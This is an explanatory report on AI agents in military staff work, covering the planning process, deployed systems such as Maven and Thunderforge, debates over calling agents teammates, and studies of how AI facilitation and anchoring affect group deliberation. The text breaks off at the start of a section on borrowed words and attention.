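# AI agents in human-machine teams: deliberation, authority, trust and leadership in military staffs

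## Commanders, staffs and the AI agents that now work with them

A military headquarters has one commander, who decides what the force will do, and a staff of officers who gather information, work out plans and turn the commander's decision into orders. For about two centuries, staff officers did this work by talking, writing and arguing with one another. In the past few years, armed forces, most visibly the American ones, have brought AI agents into this work. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and memory. These agents now sift intelligence, draft plans and recommend courses of action, which are the possible plans a staff gives its commander to choose from.

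Researchers call people and AI systems a human-machine team when they depend on one another's work in a common task, though they disagree about whether "team" is the right word. A staff advises its commander through deliberation, the exchange of information, options and objections, and researchers also ask what happens to this process when software contributes to it. If the software has already narrowed the options, it is less clear who is deciding.

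### The commander and the staff

The example used below is a brigade, a unit of roughly 3,000 to 5,000 soldiers under a colonel. The colonel answers for everything the brigade does or fails to do. The staff officers have no command of their own. They advise the colonel and issue instructions in the colonel's name.

Western armies number their staff branches. Branch 1 handles personnel, 2 intelligence, 3 operations, 4 logistics, 5 plans and 6 communications, and larger headquarters add a few more. A letter before the number gives the level: S for a brigade or battalion, G for a larger army formation, and J for a joint headquarters, which commands several services. A brigade's intelligence officer is therefore the S2. An older U.S. Army manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, divided the staff into a coordinating staff (mostly the numbered branches), a special staff (specialists such as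 the engineer and the artillery officer) and a personal staff who work directly for the commander, such as the chaplain. A chief of staff, or in smaller units an executive officer, coordinates their work.

Much of a staff officer's daily work is paperwork. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026), which draws on the author's service in the Pentagon and the White House, describes officers making charts, writing papers, delivering briefings and chasing other offices for agreement, much as their predecessors did in 1956. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a British study of command, found that today's armed forces do not differ dramatically in structure from the professional armies of Europe after Napoleon. Some writers now want to redesign the staff around AI, but so far headquarters have mostly adopted agents without changing their structure.

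### Seven steps from mission to order

The US Army plans by a fixed routine, the military decision-making process. It has seven steps:

1. *Receipt of mission.* An order arrives from above, and the staff works out how much time it has.
2. *Mission analysis.* The staff establishes what the order requires, what it knows about enemy and ground, and what it is merely assuming.
3. *Course of action development.* Planners devise several distinct ways of doing the job.
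4. *Course of action analysis.* They war-game each plan, playing the enemy's likely reactions against it move by move.
5. *Course of action comparison.* They weigh the plans against agreed criteria and settle on a recommendation.
6. *Course of action approval.* The commander picks one, changes it, or sends the staff back to work.
7. *Orders production.* The staff writes the order.

The headquarters sends out warning orders before the plan is complete so that subordinate units can start preparing. *Military Decision-Making Process*, an Army guide (Kuczynski, 2023), stresses that staffs need time and training to become expert in the routine.

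The commander's formal choice is a small part of the planning process. A handbook from the commercial publisher The Lightning Press devotes 16 pages to mission analysis, 12 to developing courses of action, 12 to war-gaming them, and two to approval. Page counts are a crude measure, but they fit the process, because the staff has already settled which facts matter and which plans are available before approval, the sixth step. Most planning agents also work in those earlier steps.

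### Command, control and mission command

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the service's main manual on the subject, defines command and control together as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces assigned or attached to that commander. Command is the lawful authority to give orders, together with responsibility for the result. Control is regulating the force once it has orders, by tracking where units are, comparing that with the plan and correcting the differences. Staffs and software both do a great deal of control. A headquarters can automate its tracking of fuel stocks, for example, without transferring any command authority.

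Mission command is one way of exercising command and control, in which the commander states the intent and leaves subordinates free to choose how to achieve it. The idea comes from Prussia, where reformers began rebuilding the army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. They had noticed that a subordinate in the field often understood the battle better than the general staff did, and would respond faster if allowed to act on that knowledge. The Germans called the result *Auftragstaktik* and wrote it into their drill regulations in 1888. A subordinate received a clear goal, the resources to reach it and a time limit. The subordinate could depart from earlier instructions if the situation demanded it, but had to stay within the superior's intent. American regulations of 1905 included the same principle: "An order should not trespass on the province of the subordinate."

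All of this requires trust. Superiors have to believe that subordinates are competent and understand the purpose, and subordinates have to believe that their superiors will back them when they take a risk. It also assumes that people far from the decision-maker hold some of the important knowledge. An AI agent in a headquarters, by contrast, works from whatever data someone has connected to it.

### Four ways an agent can take part

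Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, describes an agent as a model with tools, memory and planning loops. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when it is given a map database, a record of what it has already tried and a loop in which it checks its results and tries again. How much an agent matters in a headquarters depends largely on who starts the exchange and how much human judgment is applied before its output takes effect.

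In the most limited arrangement, consultation on request, the system answers an officer's question and then does nothing until the officer acts. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a digital map and targeting platform, often works this way. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a target that an AI model has detected, checks which weapons are nearby, and compares the options by measures such as time to strike. Maven as a whole is a decision support system, a broader category than agent, but an agent can fill the same role.

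An agent can also draft a plan, annex or briefing for an officer to edit. The US Army's experimental tool COA-GPT generates courses of action and helps planners compare them. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the tool's trial at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The laboratory hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Its programme manager, Amar Marathe, considers conveying a commander's intent to the software a major scientific hurdle, so the tool lets officers draw on a shared map as well as type. Drafting is often clerical help, but a draft plan also determines what the rest of the staff will spend its time discussing.

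In the third arrangement, the agent watches incoming data and offers advice without being asked. In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now uses the name Department of War, announced a system of this kind in its press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Agent Network's software agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the project. The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That assurance covers the last step, but not how the agents choose the few items that reach a commander from everything they scan.

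Finally, an agent can act under delegation, where a person sets the aim and the limits and the software then takes steps that no one reviews individually. Armed forces have long accepted this in narrow settings. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, note that the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles automatically once an operator had switched that mode on. In a present-day headquarters, delegation usually means routine tasks, such as formatting and sending the messages that carry out a decision someone has already made. Nichols wants to go much further and put agents under commanders as subordinates that act within their commander's intent even when they lose contact. His working example is a set of agents he runs at home as a hobby to search for underpriced computer hardware. He still holds that an agent cannot answer for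 its actions as a person in a post can, so the commander must own every authority and every risk.

One agent can fill several of these roles within a day. A planner might ask it a question, like the answer, have it write an annex, and then leave it running overnight to flag changes.

### How far this had gone by late 2026

The largest numbers come from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.2 million users in April. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform by 22 September. Staff also built their own agents on it, with 100,000 by April and, by the Department of War's count, "hundreds of thousands" within the first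 six months.

These figures come from officials promoting the programme, and they do not fit together well. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September another senior official put the number of near-daily users at about half a million. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) appeared two days after the total number of users was given as 1.7 million. Presumably the officials were counting different things. Use is very wide on any of these counts, but it is mostly office work, such as drafting memos with Gemini, so the figures reveal little about how commanders choose a plan of attack. The department launched the platform on unclassified networks, and in September officials said its extension to secret and top-secret networks was still to come.

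Thunderforge is closer to that choice. In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a prototype contract for AI-assisted planning, with the Indo-Pacific and European commands, two of the headquarters that run American operations across a whole region, due to receive it first (DefenseScoop, 2025). The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes agents that simulate war games and refine proposed courses of action, which are tasks in steps three and four of the planning process. By October 2026, both commands were using the system, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI e-book. According to the same item, agents build a simulation scenario in hours, where specialist coders used to need weeks. Much of this information comes from Scale AI, whose sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*,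 is an advertisement. It seems safe to accept that the two commands use Thunderforge, but it is harder to tell how much their planners rely on it.

Military staffs have taken the use of AI furthest in targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the Army's first experiment with Maven, in 2020, was rather unsuccessful, but that every US combatant command had licences for it by early 2026. Between those dates, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command wrote that AI tools could cut processes from hours, and sometimes days, to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

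That same month Defense One (2026) took an American strike that accidentally hit a girls' school in Iran as a sign that Maven moves targets along faster than people can check them. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and US intelligence had apparently missed that it had been fenced off years before. The outdated record was a human failure that could also have misled a slower staff, though they would have had more time to catch it. Agents add another oversight problem. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a defence intelligence official from outside the Agent Network programme expected that governing all the agents now being built would be nearly impossible.

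Other armed forces are also turning to AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Ukraine has adopted a system called Delta, Israel has adopted two called Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with its own. All of them use AI to gather and sort intelligence for military decisions, usually about targets. NATO bought a version of Maven for its operational command in March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. These are decision support systems in the broad sense, and much less is public about planning agents outside the United States.

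### An invented case: the river crossing

In an invented case, a brigade has to cross a river, and its commander has 40 minutes to choose between a northern and a southern crossing site. The operations officer asks a planning agent to compare the two, and the agent recommends north with a stated confidence of 85%. The figure is unlabeled, so it could be the chance that a northern crossing succeeds or the chance that north is the better site given the data the agent had. The agent had also generated a third option, to wait a day for bridging equipment, but discarded it, so the commander's screen shows only north and south.

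Three officers in the room each know something against north that nobody gave the agent:

- The intelligence officer has a fresh, unconfirmed report of enemy drone operators on the high ground above the northern site.
- The engineer has heard from a patrol that rain has softened the northern exit bank. Trucks could still get up it, but tanks would be slow.
- The logistics officer learned this morning that a culvert on the road to the northern site has collapsed, so fuel would have to take a half-day detour.

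Nobody has been careless, but one report was too uncertain to enter in the system, another came by radio, and a third is in a spreadsheet that only the logistics section opens. The spreadsheet is a realistic detail. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of the data such systems need exists only in individual units' slides and home-made spreadsheets, and they rank access to it as a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

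Each of the three officers knows a fact that the other two don't. Any one of these facts makes the northern crossing somewhat worse, but a commander might still reasonably choose it. All three together make the southern crossing better. They also make it worth asking higher headquarters for the extra day, provided somebody finds out that the agent had that option and dropped it.

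## What makes something a team member and not a tool

Suppose the engineer at the river crossing, rather than the planning agent, had considered waiting a day for bridging equipment and then dropped the idea. The commander could ask why, and the engineer would owe an answer. The other officers might also feel that a colleague should have mentioned the option unprompted. When the agent drops the same option, it is less clear what has gone wrong. The agent may be an adviser that has let the group down, or it may be equipment with a badly designed screen, in which case the fault lies with its designers or with whoever failed to check what the screen left out.

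People who argue over whether AI agents are "teammates" are often choosing between these two descriptions, and they tend to start from different ideas of what a team is.

### Two accounts of membership

Philosophers approach the question through shared agency, which covers activities such as walking together, painting a house together or completing a football pass (*Shared Agency*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Two strangers on a crowded pavement adjust to each other to avoid colliding, but they are not walking together. The philosopher Michael Bratman tried to work out what they lack. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists three features of shared activity in the full sense: the participants respond to one another, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting one another in it. Each must also intend that they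 act together, through individual plans that mesh. If the operations officer plans to cross at dawn and the logistics officer plans to deliver the fuel at noon, their plans do not mesh, and people who share the activity will want to fix that. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a discussion of Bratman's later work, includes a further condition, that each person's intention persists only as long as the other's does.

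Margaret Gilbert's rival theory adds answerability. As Bratman (2008) describes it, people who act together enter a joint commitment, which entitles each of them to hold the others accountable for doing their part. These obligations need not be moral, so presumably two people committing a burglary together can have them too. Bratman's and Gilbert's conditions combined are demanding, since a team member must share the intention, be committed to the goal and answer to the others.

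Researchers who study automation have a more functional account, which starts from what a machine must do before people can work with it properly. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, say that people must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they see a need. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, stress that participants must be able to predict one another, which requires common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that each can take the others to have. The functional account also includes interdependence, meaning that each member's work depends on what the others do. Bratman's later theory also requires interdependence, but between people's intentions, which is a much stronger condition.

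On the functional account, being a team member still takes more than good engineering. Klein, Woods and colleagues, in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, start from what they call a basic compact. rlucas7 (2025), in *Notes from Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player*, summarises its first part as an agreement that the participants intend to work together. Klein and colleagues observe that this agreement is mostly tacit, and that partners rely on subtle signals to show whether they are still taking part. An engineer who gave up on the bridging equipment would probably have sighed or crossed something out, and somebody might have noticed, but the agent's screen just showed two options.

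### The argument against counting agents as members

The case against membership can be set out premise by premise:

1. The members of a team share its goal.
2. They adjust what they do to one another.
3. Others can hold them to account for their part.
4. An AI agent does not share the goal, and nobody can hold it to account.
5. So an AI agent is not a member of a team.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The sceptic has the easier job, because failing one requirement is enough to exclude an agent. A defender must show, for both the shared goal and accountability, either that agents meet the requirement or that team members do not need to. The premise about mutual adjustment does not exclude agents, which do adjust, but it helps to exclude other things.

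A conscript driving a fuel truck for the brigade may not care who holds the river and may only want to go home. Most people would still say the driver belongs to the crew. So if sharing a goal means caring about it, a team member does not have to share the team's goal.

A sceptic could weaken the requirement so that members need only intend to do their part. Bratman seems to have allowed for something like this. In a lecture on joint action, Butterfill quotes Bratman's remark that coerced activity may be "ill-described as a cooperative activity" and still count as a shared intentional one. On Butterfill's reading, Bratman's theory does not make commitment or freedom from coercion necessary for acting together. But the weaker the requirement, the harder it is to explain why an agent that chooses each step to serve the commander's stated aim fails to meet it. The sceptic can reply that the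 conscript has real intentions and the software has only something that works like them, but a headquarters cannot wait for philosophers to settle that dispute about minds. The conscript clearly meets the accountability requirement, since the army can punish desertion and the rest of the crew can be angry with a driver who falls asleep.

A good field manual may shape a staff's work more than most of the officers do. It is completely predictable, and it gives the staff common ground because everyone has read the same edition. But it isn't a team member, because the staff depends on it and it doesn't adjust in turn to what the staff learns, such as an engineer's report that a riverbank is soft.

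A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, made the same point about a soldier's gun, helmet and map in *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*. It also said that people who each report separately to a superior officer and receive individual orders are not a team. By that standard, the brigade's three officers are not much of a team during their 40 minutes either, unless they start talking to one another. An agent that only answers when asked is closer to the manual than to an officer.

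A dog that searches for mines adjusts to its handler, and the handler adjusts to the dog. The dog probably works for a reward, without knowing that it is clearing a route for a brigade. If it misses a mine, investigators will question the handler. So if the dog is a member of the team, a member doesn't have to share the team's goal or be accountable for its work, and lacking either doesn't rule out AI agents.

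The National Academies committee took roughly this route, citing the military's long history of working with birds and mammals when it rejected the idea that every member of a military team must be human. But armies are not consistent about dogs. Nichols points out that the US Army calls its mine-detector dogs a specialised detection tool, yet assigns missions to dog teams and tracks their readiness. A sceptic can say that the handler is the member and the dog is what makes the handler good at finding mines. I don't think

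 the dog settles the matter for either side, because people who disagree about agents can disagree about dogs in the same way.

Suppose the brigade's planning agent keeps a record of earlier operations. When the colonel starts to favour the northern crossing site, the agent posts an unrequested warning that vehicles got stuck on the exit bank in two earlier crossings after heavy rain, and that nobody has entered a survey of this bank. A good staff officer would do the same. The agent has adjusted to the group and, at least outwardly, supported it. It has also served the goal beyond its instructions, which the conscript does not do.

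Memory and initiative make the agent a more useful participant, but they don't make it any more accountable. If the warning is wrong and delays the brigade by a day, the agent bears no consequences. It has, as Nichols puts it, "no career to end", although someone can wipe its memory or rewrite its instructions.

They can also make it harder to predict, which is a problem for the functional account. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty about agents. An agent can change its course of action midway through a task. It can write fluently whether or not it has good evidence. It can also change from one session to the next, as its maker updates the model, someone gives it new tools or its memory fills up, so officers who have learned how it behaves may later find that it behaves differently. People are unpredictable too, but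 Lou and colleagues note that shared norms and accountability constrain them. If so, the two accounts overlap, since colleagues can predict one another partly because each expects to answer for what they do.

The argument therefore counts against one kind of membership, in which a member is accountable for the team's results. Its premise about goals is weak, but accountability matters in a staff because a commander needs to know who is responsible for a piece of advice. An agent can take part in the team's work so fully that officers must coordinate with it much as they would with a colleague, and still not be accountable for the result. Human staff officers do the work and are accountable for it, so armies have rarely needed separate words for the two roles.

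### Is "team" a useful word?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to the word "teammate" mainly because of its effect on designers and users. In a 2021 piece that the National Academies committee quotes, Shneiderman doubts that designers can deliver a perfect teammate and expects users to end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed". Shneiderman prefers the terms supertools, tele-bots or active appliances, which make clear that the system serves people's goals and that people stay in control. The committee lists Groom and Nass (2007) and Klein, Feltovich and Woods (2005) as making similar points. A year earlier, members of the second group had set out ten hard requirements for making automation a team player. Their two positions are consistent, because the difficulty of the requirements gives them good reason to object when a vendor assumes that its product meets them.

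The committee granted that these arguments have merit, and that the AI systems of the time fell well short of being effective teammates. It kept the word because a definition of a good teammate gives engineers a goal, because designers of mixed teams can draw on decades of research on human teams, including how members back one another up, and because more capable machines need more coordination. The committee also denied that calling a person and an AI system a team makes them equal in authority or responsibility. One of its examples is the response to the 2021 collapse of a block of flats in Surfside, Florida, where people worked with search dogs and drones that did not need to search as a person would.

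This is a reasonable defence of "teammate" as a design goal, but it gives an officer much less reason to regard a particular agent as a teammate today.

*From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021) is a study of the Australian Army that draws on interviews with 17 serving officers and a civilian expert. It describes a future in which autonomous systems become as integral to military operations as soldiers, which would make them de facto team members "in a functional sense". That qualification matters because something can be indispensable to an army, as fuel is, without being a team member.

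### Subordinates and dogs

Under Nichols's plan to treat agents as subordinates, the commander carries the whole burden of command. Human subordinates would share it, because they answer for how they use the authority they receive. Nichols's stated purpose is to keep any human from hiding behind what an agent did, and "not to dignify agents".

Nichols also makes a weaker argument, based on a US memorandum of June 2026, which calls for autonomous systems that "respect the chain of command". Nichols reasons that respect requires being able to choose to break a rule, which subordinates can do and tools cannot. But software can break a rule without choosing to in any sense that matters for respect. Such failures show that the software needs supervision, which is also true of a faulty tool.

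Agents also differ from human subordinates in how they fail. Nichols notes that one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others, whereas a thousand agents may run on the same model and share its flaw. A commander who asks several copies of one agent for a second opinion may therefore not get independent advice.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares the people in charge of AI systems to the handlers of combat dogs. A combat dog is well trained and usually reliable, but nobody can see into its mind, and it may act against its handler's wishes. The handler has to know when to keep it on the leash and is responsible for what it does off the leash. Wood finds two other comparisons from the military literature inadequate. Child soldiers are too unpredictable, and the comparison also raises moral problems. The centaur, half human and half horse, suggests a fusion of person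 and machine, which hides how much the machine does by itself.

Wood therefore thinks handlers should be present while engineers train the system, try to trick or break it, and take part in repairs after an operation. Buying a trained dog does not ensure that it will obey its new owner, and Wood thinks the same is true of AI.

Wood also says where the comparison with dogs fails. A fault can spread through networked machines, unlike one dog's mistake. Handlers must watch for different signs, because AI systems go wrong through programming errors or bad data rather than fear or frenzy. Soldiers may grow too attached to the machines. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot, although such robots are meant to spare people that kind of risk. Wood argues that handlers will take better care if they view AI systems as collaborators, but does not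 claim that these systems are agents in the philosophical sense.

The model suits a robot with a regular operator better than a planning agent. Staff officers who use Gemini on GenAI.mil had no part in training it, and its maker can change it after they have got used to it. A dog handler can also watch the dog, whereas the planning agent at the river discarded an option out of sight, and that was its most important work. Even so, Wood and Nichols agree that responsibility stays with identifiable people, though how the law assigns it is a separate question.

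### Five arrangements under one name

Experiments on "human-AI teams" cover very different arrangements. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, searched three databases for papers from before April 2025 and found 54 relevant experiments in 53 papers. They sorted the experiments using categories from the psychology of human teams: how members' tasks depend on one another, whether members could swap roles, who leads, and how communication flows. Five types of team appeared at least three times.

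| Type | How it works | Leadership | Example | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | The AI makes a suggestion, then one person decides | One leader | Naming the dog breed in a photograph | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more members with different roles work closely together | Shared | A human pilot and photographer fly with an AI navigator | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person and one AI need each other to finish the task | One leader | A cooking game in which each controls different steps | 6 |
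| Paired equanimity | One person and one AI do the same job | Shared | Two players in a car-football video game | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more members do the same job | Shared | People and an AI agree on quiz answers | 3 |

Researchers' definitions do little to separate these cases. One recent definition, which Hughes and Habli quote, describes humans and AI systems "acting as team members" with "unique and complementary capabilities". The first phrase is circular, and the second excludes teams whose members all do the same job. Hughes and Habli struggle to say how an assistant-type AI is more than a tool, since the person could do the whole task alone and makes every final decision. Under a strict reading of the definition, 25 of the 54 experiments would not involve teams.

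Hughes and Habli warn against applying findings from one type to another. The warning is especially relevant to a military staff, which has many advisers and one commander. In their tables, every experiment with a single designated leader had only one human, and every experiment with several humans had shared or rotating leadership, so none tested a group of people advising one leader alongside an AI system. No experiment deliberately gave people and AI opposing views to negotiate over, although objections are a large part of what a commander needs from a staff. Many of the experiments also used games as tasks.

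### What the label "teammate" changes

Researchers can partly test Shneiderman's worry by changing what people call a system and seeing whether they behave differently. The available evidence comes from civilians. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* reports a study that put 46 all-human teams through a teamwork simulation and led some of them to believe that their teammates were autonomous agents. In interviews afterwards, those teams described their teamwork differently from the others.

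In interviews for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers said that treating a language model as a teammate made it harder to justify decisions and to tell who was responsible for an error. Some delayed or avoided using capable systems for that reason. Treating the model as a teammate did help with brainstorming, where nobody had to take responsibility for the output yet. A military staff might therefore find this approach harmless when collecting ideas for courses of action but run into trouble when it has to recommend one.

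Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They gave human resources and finance managers five documents with errors planted in them and 20 minutes to review as many as possible. The documents were identical, but some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft them. Others read that the drafts came from an employee who reported to them, either ALEX-3, an AI, or Alex, a human.

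Across all 813 managers in the analysis, the label made no detectable difference to the main outcomes. It did make a difference among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, who were 23% of those in the initial survey. In that group, the AI employee label had these effects compared with the AI tool label:

- The score for finding errors without raising false alarms fell by about 7 points from 44 out of 100, a drop of roughly 16%.
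- Requests for a further review rose by about 22 percentage points from 50%, even though an unnecessary request cost the manager money.
- The share of accountability that managers assigned to themselves fell by about 9 percentage points from 51%, while the AI system's share rose by about 8 points from 19%.

The managers checked the drafts less well themselves and more often asked someone else to check them. Those who believed a human named Alex had written the drafts showed no comparable decline.

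This finding needs some caution because the overall result was null and, if the 23% share held among the 813, the group had fewer than 200 managers, split across three conditions. The descriptions also differed in more than the label, since managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, so time on the team cannot easily explain the whole effect. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that people were becoming lazier because they felt able to shift accountability to the technology. The experiment found weaker checking and a shift in accountability, but it did not show that one caused the other.

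Such labels are already common in business. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of executives saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. Nichols wants the Pentagon to count its agents as it counts other forces, recording how many there are, who has authority over them and how ready they are. That would come close to putting agents on the organisation chart, where Wiles and colleagues found weaker checking. Their suggested remedy, which would also suit Nichols's purpose, is to pair every agent with a person responsible for its work and to set review standards so that people do not ask for another check instead of doing their own.

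## How group deliberation changes when an AI system contributes

The managers in that experiment worked alone. Staff officers usually develop advice together, so an agent can also affect a headquarters by changing what its officers say to one another. It can prompt an officer to share a fact that no one else knows, or make that fact seem not worth mentioning. Its first proposal can frame the discussion, and officers can adopt its words and topics. Officers who would otherwise have formed separate judgments may all repeat the same output. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from civilians, typically strangers who exchanged text messages online for a few minutes.

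### The river crossing as a hidden profile

The brigade's choice between north and south is a hidden profile, a decision task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling what each alone knows. Suppose, using invented scores, that the facts everyone knows, such as a shorter route and better cover, put the northern site two points ahead. The drone report, the soft bank and the collapsed culvert each take one point off the northern site, leaving it one point behind.

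| Facts on the table | Northern site's lead |
|---|---|
| Only what everyone knows | +2 |
| Plus one officer's private fact | +1 |
| Plus two officers' private facts | 0 |
| Plus all three private facts | −1 |

Three officers who each reason perfectly from what they know will all recommend the northern site, so a vote would be unanimous and wrong. If two of them shared their information, they would reach a tie. The southern site comes out ahead only once all three have shared what they know.

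Psychologists build laboratory tasks in the same way. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked groups of five to choose a host city for a sporting event from three invented candidates. Each good fact about a city counted +1 and each bad one −1. When all the facts were counted, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only some of the facts, and on the facts any one member saw, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron 1 or 2. Of the groups that received no help, 31% chose Eldoron.

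Earlier research explains much of this failure. Facts that several members know come up more often than facts that only one knows. Members also tend to share what supports the option they already prefer, and some hardly speak. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) add in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* that people discount information that runs against their first preference, and find information more persuasive when someone else can corroborate it. Both tendencies work against the intelligence officer, because the drone report counts against the favoured option and no one else in the room has seen it.

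A planning agent that reads the brigade's shared database can tilt discussion further toward facts the whole staff already knows, because it repeats those facts and attaches a percentage to its conclusion.

### Getting the facts out

An agent can also manage a discussion without recommending anything. Alsobay and colleagues distinguish process interventions, which structure a discussion by keeping time, calling on quiet members or summarising, from content interventions, in which the facilitator contributes its own judgment.

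In November 2026 Córdova and colleagues reported a test of a facilitator that worked mainly on process. They recruited 414 people online and divided them into 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings. For each candidate, each member saw four ratings that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. The ratings each member saw favored a different candidate.

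A third of the groups worked unaided. In another third, OpenAI's GPT-5 model sent each member private messages, and in the rest it posted to the whole group. The model had no access to the ratings. Whenever someone posted a message, the model scored three possible interventions for usefulness from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate message arguing against the option the group was settling on. It sent the highest-scoring intervention only if the score was above 70.

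Of the 46 unaided groups, 15 (32.6%) chose the right candidate. With the facilitator, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, whether its messages were private or public. The odds of success were 2.69 times higher with the facilitator (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28). This is a large improvement, but with so few groups the true effect could be much smaller.

Alsobay and colleagues found no such improvement. Each of their 281 groups had no facilitator, a single written reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, which posted every 90 seconds. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than unaided groups did, and every member contributed something new in 61% of them, compared with 39% of unaided groups. Yet only 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose Eldoron, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rate in unaided groups. Human facilitators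 did not help either.

Many of these groups had heard enough to choose correctly. If the GPT-4o groups had added up the facts their members mentioned, 63% would have picked Eldoron. They seem to have given more weight to facts about Myloria, the city they all liked at the start. GPT-4o had instructions to keep score of the pros and cons, so a running tally in the chat does not reliably prevent this.

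Córdova and colleagues may have got a different result partly because they used a newer model, smaller groups and better-timed messages. Their task also differed in a way that matters for a staff, because group members began with different favourites and so had something to argue about. Everyone in Alsobay's groups began with the same wrong favourite, as the three officers at the river do.

The two research teams also scored success differently. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of their improvement may therefore come from help in reaching full agreement. Members of groups that received private messages did not reveal significantly more of their private facts about the best candidate, but their groups still chose correctly more often.

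### Anchoring on the first plan

Anchoring is the pull of the first proposal on all later thinking. In a group, it works partly by changing what people choose to talk about. Suppose the planning agent opens the brigade's meeting by recommending the northern site. The engineer, who might have raised the soft bank as a reason to cross elsewhere, starts working out how to get tanks up it. The logistics officer looks for a way to shorten the fuel detour. Each treats a fact only they know as a problem to solve within the northern plan, and may solve it without telling the others. Their work is sensible, but nobody puts the three facts together. Objecting also becomes harder, because overturning a finished plan takes more effort than suggesting a site before any plan exists.

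The military evidence for this comes from one team in one wargame. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes the game, held on 18 July 2025 at the US Army War College, a school for senior officers. The team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged its use at first because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed, the players asked it for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players did not notice this until 30 minutes into the game, and even then one of them deferred to Donovan: "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf judge that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

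That remark also sounds like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. The two explanations can't be separated because the account describes no comparison team that started from a flawed human plan, and players might have stuck with such a plan just as long. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence anecdotal. The warning is still plausible, because the flaw was a basic one that a staff would normally look for early.

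Another exercise in the same article gave a partly contrary result. On 1 July 2025, Army strategists in training used the AI system Donovan to help work out American responses to a Chinese cyberattack. They departed from Donovan's first recommendation by settling on a far less aggressive policy. But neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator considered a serious omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about unprecedented situations because of how it is designed. They also report from earlier experiments that such models lack reliable calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory.

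These claims go well beyond what the exercise showed. The scenario did not mention Taiwan and the human students missed it too, so the omission cannot reveal a limit specific to machines. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and its failures are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do, since they are far stronger at reasoning, calculation and long tasks.

Anchoring depends less on the model than on how people treat an early proposal. A better model will produce fewer flawed plans, but officers may then look less carefully for the flaws that remain.

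### Borrowed words and attention

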